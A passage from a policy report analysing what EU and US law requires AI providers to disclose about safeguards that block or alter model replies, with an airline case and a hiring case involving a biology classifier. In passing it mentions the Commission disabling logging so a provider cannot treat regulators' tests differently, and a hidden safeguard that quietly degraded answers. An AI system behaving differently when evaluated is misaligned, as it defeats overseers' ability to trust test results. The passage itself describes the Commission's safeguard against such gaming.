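Some safeguards work only if the customer does not notice them, and neither coarse categories nor limits on who can read the records can preserve them. If the outline shows that the provider altered the prompt, it reveals the intervention. Providers would have to make such safeguards visible, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's, or keep them out of the operator's view and let an auditor check how providers use them.

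Privacy is a separate problem, because a full record might contain medical details, passwords or a passenger's travel plans. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing metadata instead of raw text where possible, and logging who looks at the records. *Mandato* replaces sensitive values with hashes, so that someone can reveal a value later and prove it is the original.

A plain hash does not hide a value that is easy to guess, as Beshane warns. A six-character booking reference made of letters and digits has only about 2.2 billion possibilities, and a computer could hash them all within minutes to find the match. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this if that value stays secret. Metadata that links a named employee to a refused biology request could harm that person even if it contains none of the conversation, so limiting who can read it matters too.

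Under a zero data retention agreement, a provider could still keep part of a decision record, because most of the fields in the example contain no customer text. The provider could keep the versions, steps and category with a protected hash of the request, while the airline kept the request and the random value used in the hash. The added instruction is the provider's own wording, so the provider could store it once under a version number. This division is this report's synthesis, and existing contracts might have to change to allow it. Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation may be impossible under zero data retention, and suggest limiting which customers can have such an agreement.

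To appeal, the airline would send the auditor the passenger's question and the random value. The auditor would check them against the hash and run the replay. If the airline had deleted the question too, the record could still show which rule had taken effect, but nobody could test whether the added instruction had made the answer vague.

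## What the law requires providers to reveal

None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States would require a provider to show the airline a decision record. The duties in force in December 2026 mostly concern general documents about a model, and only a public authority can compel a provider to give access to its systems.

| Who receives the information | Main duties in force in December 2026 | Would they explain one suppressed reply? |
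|---|---|---|
| Operator | Documentation under the EU AI Act | No |
| Auditor | Access promised in the EU's voluntary code of practice | Only by chance |
| Regulator | Documents and model access under the EU AI Act; incident reports under California's SB 53 | Possibly, if the European Commission investigated |
| Public | Training-data summaries in the EU; safety plans and model reports in California | No |
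| Person affected by a decision | An explanation from the organisation that made the decision, under EU data protection law | Only as far as that organisation knows |

The AI Act calls an operator that builds a tool on someone else's model a "downstream provider", and an organisation that uses an AI system in its work a "deployer". The airline is both. The company that put the model on the EU market owes the airline documentation, and that company may not be the one hosting the model. An operator that uses an OpenAI model through Azure may therefore need documents about the model from OpenAI, although the content filter belongs to Microsoft.

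### What operators can ask for

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires model providers to give downstream providers up-to-date documentation that offers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, subject to protection for trade secrets. This duty began on August 2, 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

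The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the documentation, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, architecture, number of parameters, maximum input size and training data. Knowing the model's size would not help the airline with a vague reply about refunds. The list does not mention classifiers, refusal rates, routing or request logs. The closest entries, required only "where applicable", cover how the model interacts with external software and the versions of relevant software.

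An operator could argue that if a classifier blocks harmless questions, that is a limitation operators need to understand. The provider could reply that Article 53 covers only the model, and that the classifier is a separate program. The provider's reading fits the wording of the rule, but the operator's fits its purpose better, because customers cannot buy the model without the classifier. Even if the operator won, it would get a general description of the classifier, not an account of how it handled a particular request.

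The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its transparency chapter agree to answer downstream providers' requests for further information needed to understand the model or comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but Article 53 lets providers use the code to demonstrate compliance. The airline could therefore ask whether any safeguard treats questions about refunds as requests for legal advice, and cite a deadline for the answer.

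### Logs and explanations

The Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and its deployer to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Deployers must also monitor the system and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.

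None of this applies yet, because the EU postponed it in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The duties for recruitment and similar uses moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Other high-risk deadlines, mainly those for AI in regulated products, moved to 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

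From December 2, 2026, older systems that generate text, images, audio or video must comply with the Act's transparency rules on marking synthetic content, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. A mark on the airline's answer could show that AI wrote it, but wouldn't explain why the answer was vague.

Even after December 2027, the logging duties will probably not cover records on the model provider's side of the API, such as the classifier's score. The operator does not control those logs, and the model provider is not the supplier of the hiring or credit system built on its model.

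Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The model provider has no matching duty to the deployer, so the deployer may have to explain a decision without knowing why the model returned no reply.

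The start date is also unclear. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2, 2026, and the article is not in the chapter that the Omnibus postponed. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in that chapter, so a deployer could argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect alongside the equivalent right in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR right is in force and entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.

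### What regulators can demand

The European Commission has much stronger powers than any customer. Since August 2, 2026, *Article 92* of the EU AI Act has allowed it to evaluate a model when the information it has requested is insufficient to check whether the provider complies with the Act. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole.

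The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, details what the Commission can request: API access, source code, weights, access to the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model. It can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have. Altman promised outside evaluators similar access, but a provider that refuses the Commission can be fined.

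The Commission can also require a provider to switch off logging that would track the Commission's tests, which makes it harder for the provider to treat those tests differently.

The European Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate AI models. In judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with model providers over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo would have to disclose their agreements with OpenAI. The rule protects against bias but could also count against some of the people who know these systems best.

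An investigator with these powers could find the classifier, threshold and routing rule behind a single reply. However, the Commission can use the powers only to check compliance or investigate systemic risk, and vague answers about refunds are unlikely to justify either.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than a safeguard would cause by wrongly blocking a customer.

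### What auditors and the public get

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU code promise to have independent external evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they search early and find nobody qualified. They also promise to give enough outside evaluators free access after release to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's reasoning.

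That last version would be very useful for finding out whether a safeguard had blocked a question. But evaluators get access to study systemic risks, so they would learn why a customer's reply was blocked only if the same safeguard mattered to that research.

American measures give auditors more official recognition than access:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What an auditor gets | What an operator gets |
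|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | No right of access | Published safety plans and model reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Main duties start January 1, 2027 | No right of access | Similar published documents |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | Access for a yearly compliance audit | A summary and a redacted report |
| California SB 813 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; designation rules due by January 1, 2028 | The chance of official designation | Nothing directly |
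| California AB 1405 | Signed; registry due by January 1, 2029 | Registration and rules on independence | A public register of auditors |
| White House accord | Signed, but voluntary | Assessments on terms agreed with each company | Nothing |

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When they release a model, they must also publish a report that covers the model's intended uses, restrictions on its use, and their risk assessments, including the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Operators can read both documents, and much of their content overlaps with system cards. The law firm Akerman points out that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides a clear way to verify that a company follows its plan.

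Illinois's SB 315 makes an independent audit compulsory. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law as closely modelled on the California and New York laws, with the audit as its main addition. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the audit duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

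According to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its safety plan. If the plan promises something about production classifiers, the audit could show whether the developer keeps that promise. A customer whose request was blocked could not require the auditor to look it up, and the law gives customers no right to sue.

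California's other two laws deal with who can call themselves an auditor. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". These organisations can charge the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Under the law's express terms, no company has to hire one. An operator could pay such an organisation to examine its own product, but the model provider would not have to cooperate.

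CalMatters' *AB 1405* describes a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts the covered audits must be registered, and auditors may not conduct an audit if a financial or other tie would compromise their independence. The auditor gives its report to the audited company, so customers see the report only if that company shares it.

The White House accord of September 2026 covers every major American developer. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external assessment and oversight by a board committee. Auditors are to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the clause quoted in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They could therefore examine whether a safeguard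 blocks too much. But the findings go to the board committee, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and names no common auditor.

### What platforms must tell their users

European law already requires online platforms to give individual reasons of the kind the airline would like. Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, a hosting service has to send a user a statement of reasons when it restricts their content or account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms. The statement must cover:

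- what the service restricted, and where and for how long the restriction applies
- the facts the service relied on
- whether it used automated means to find the content or make the decision
- the law or contract term involved, and why the content falls under it
- how the user can challenge the decision

The duty also covers demotion, so a platform must tell a user when it leaves their post up but makes it harder to find. Fable 5's hidden safeguard worked similarly, giving customers a worse answer rather than no answer.

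Article 17 probably does not cover a suppressed model reply. It protects information that a user supplied and asked the service to store, whereas the provider's model writes the reply. The case is less clear when a classifier blocks the prompt, because the customer supplied it. But the customer sent the prompt for processing, and a service that processes a request and returns an answer does not easily fit the definition of hosting.

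Account suspensions come closest to being covered by Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which applies when a hosting service suspends an account because of what the user supplied. Some AI services store customers' files and conversations, but the Act does not make clear whether they count as hosting services. If they do, a customer who lost access over flagged prompts could demand the facts and the contract term behind the decision, and OpenAI's warning emails and error codes would need to contain considerably more information.

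A refusal from Anthropic's API provides about half of what Article 17 calls for. It usually names a policy area but gives no facts specific to the request and no way to appeal.

Article 17 does not require a score or a threshold, and it exempts deceptive commercial content sent in bulk. These limits address an objection providers might raise, that fuller reasons would help attackers. Platforms have filed billions of statements of reasons in a public database, so the volume is manageable. But a statement that cites only a broad contract term may be hardly more useful than the word `bio`.

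### A hiring tool with missing summaries

Suppose a vaccine company in Ireland builds its own recruitment tool on a hosted model. The tool summarises 600 applications for laboratory jobs, and recruiters use the summaries to draw up a shortlist. Afterwards, the company finds that nobody read 14 of the applications because they had no summary. Its logs show a refusal for each, nine in the biology category and five with no category. The nine applicants may have described work with dangerous viruses, which would be a good reason to interview them.

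The company can fix the immediate harm on its own by having someone read the 14 applications. To prevent a repeat, it needs to know what triggered the refusals.

| What the company wants | From whom | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Current documentation of the model's limitations | Model provider | It can demand this under Article 53 |
| An answer to a specific question, such as whether biology checks read attached CVs | Model provider | Normally within 14 days, if the provider signed the code and the company needs the answer |
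| Help with a candidate's data protection request | Model provider, where it processes data on the company's behalf | It can demand this under the GDPR, but probably not the classifier's settings |
| An investigation | European Commission | It can complain, but the Commission decides whether to act |
| The passage, score, threshold and classifier version behind each refusal | Model provider | No right to any of these |

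Downstream providers can complain under Article 89 of the AI Act, which took effect on August 2, 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 89 Monitoring Actions*, a complaint must describe the facts, name the provisions involved and give reasons. A false alarm does not in itself break the Act, so the company should not complain only that the classifier was wrong. Its case would be stronger if the documentation had never mentioned a biology check, because it could then argue that the provider had failed to explain a limitation.

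The European Commission asks companies that complain about a model provider to submit a signed form, supporting evidence where possible, and an explanation of why they count as downstream providers. Its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* warns that complaints are not anonymous, so a small customer might hesitate to complain about a supplier it depends on. If a complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant's views before closing the proceedings without a decision. But the complainant cannot see the case file, because the implementing regulation gives access only to the provider under investigation.

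The company has this route because it built the tool. SpringLex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions* defines a downstream provider as one that supplies an AI system with a model integrated into it. If the company had bought a finished recruitment product, it would be only a deployer and would have to send its questions to the vendor, which would have to pass them to the model provider.

A rejected candidate can ask the company for an explanation. If the software effectively left the 14 people off the shortlist with no human check, the GDPR right probably applies, since the regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The company could truthfully tell nine of them that an automated biology safeguard had blocked the summary and that no recruiter had then read the application, which is a fairly good explanation of the decision. It could tell the other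 five only that a safeguard had intervened, without naming its subject.

The company's position should improve on December 2, 2027, when Article 25 of the AI Act begins to apply to recruitment systems. The company and its model provider will then need a written agreement on the information, technical access and help the company needs to meet its own duties. The company could ask for the step, category and classifier version behind every refusal. But the article does not list those items, and it protects trade secrets, so the provider could offer its ordinary documentation instead. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.
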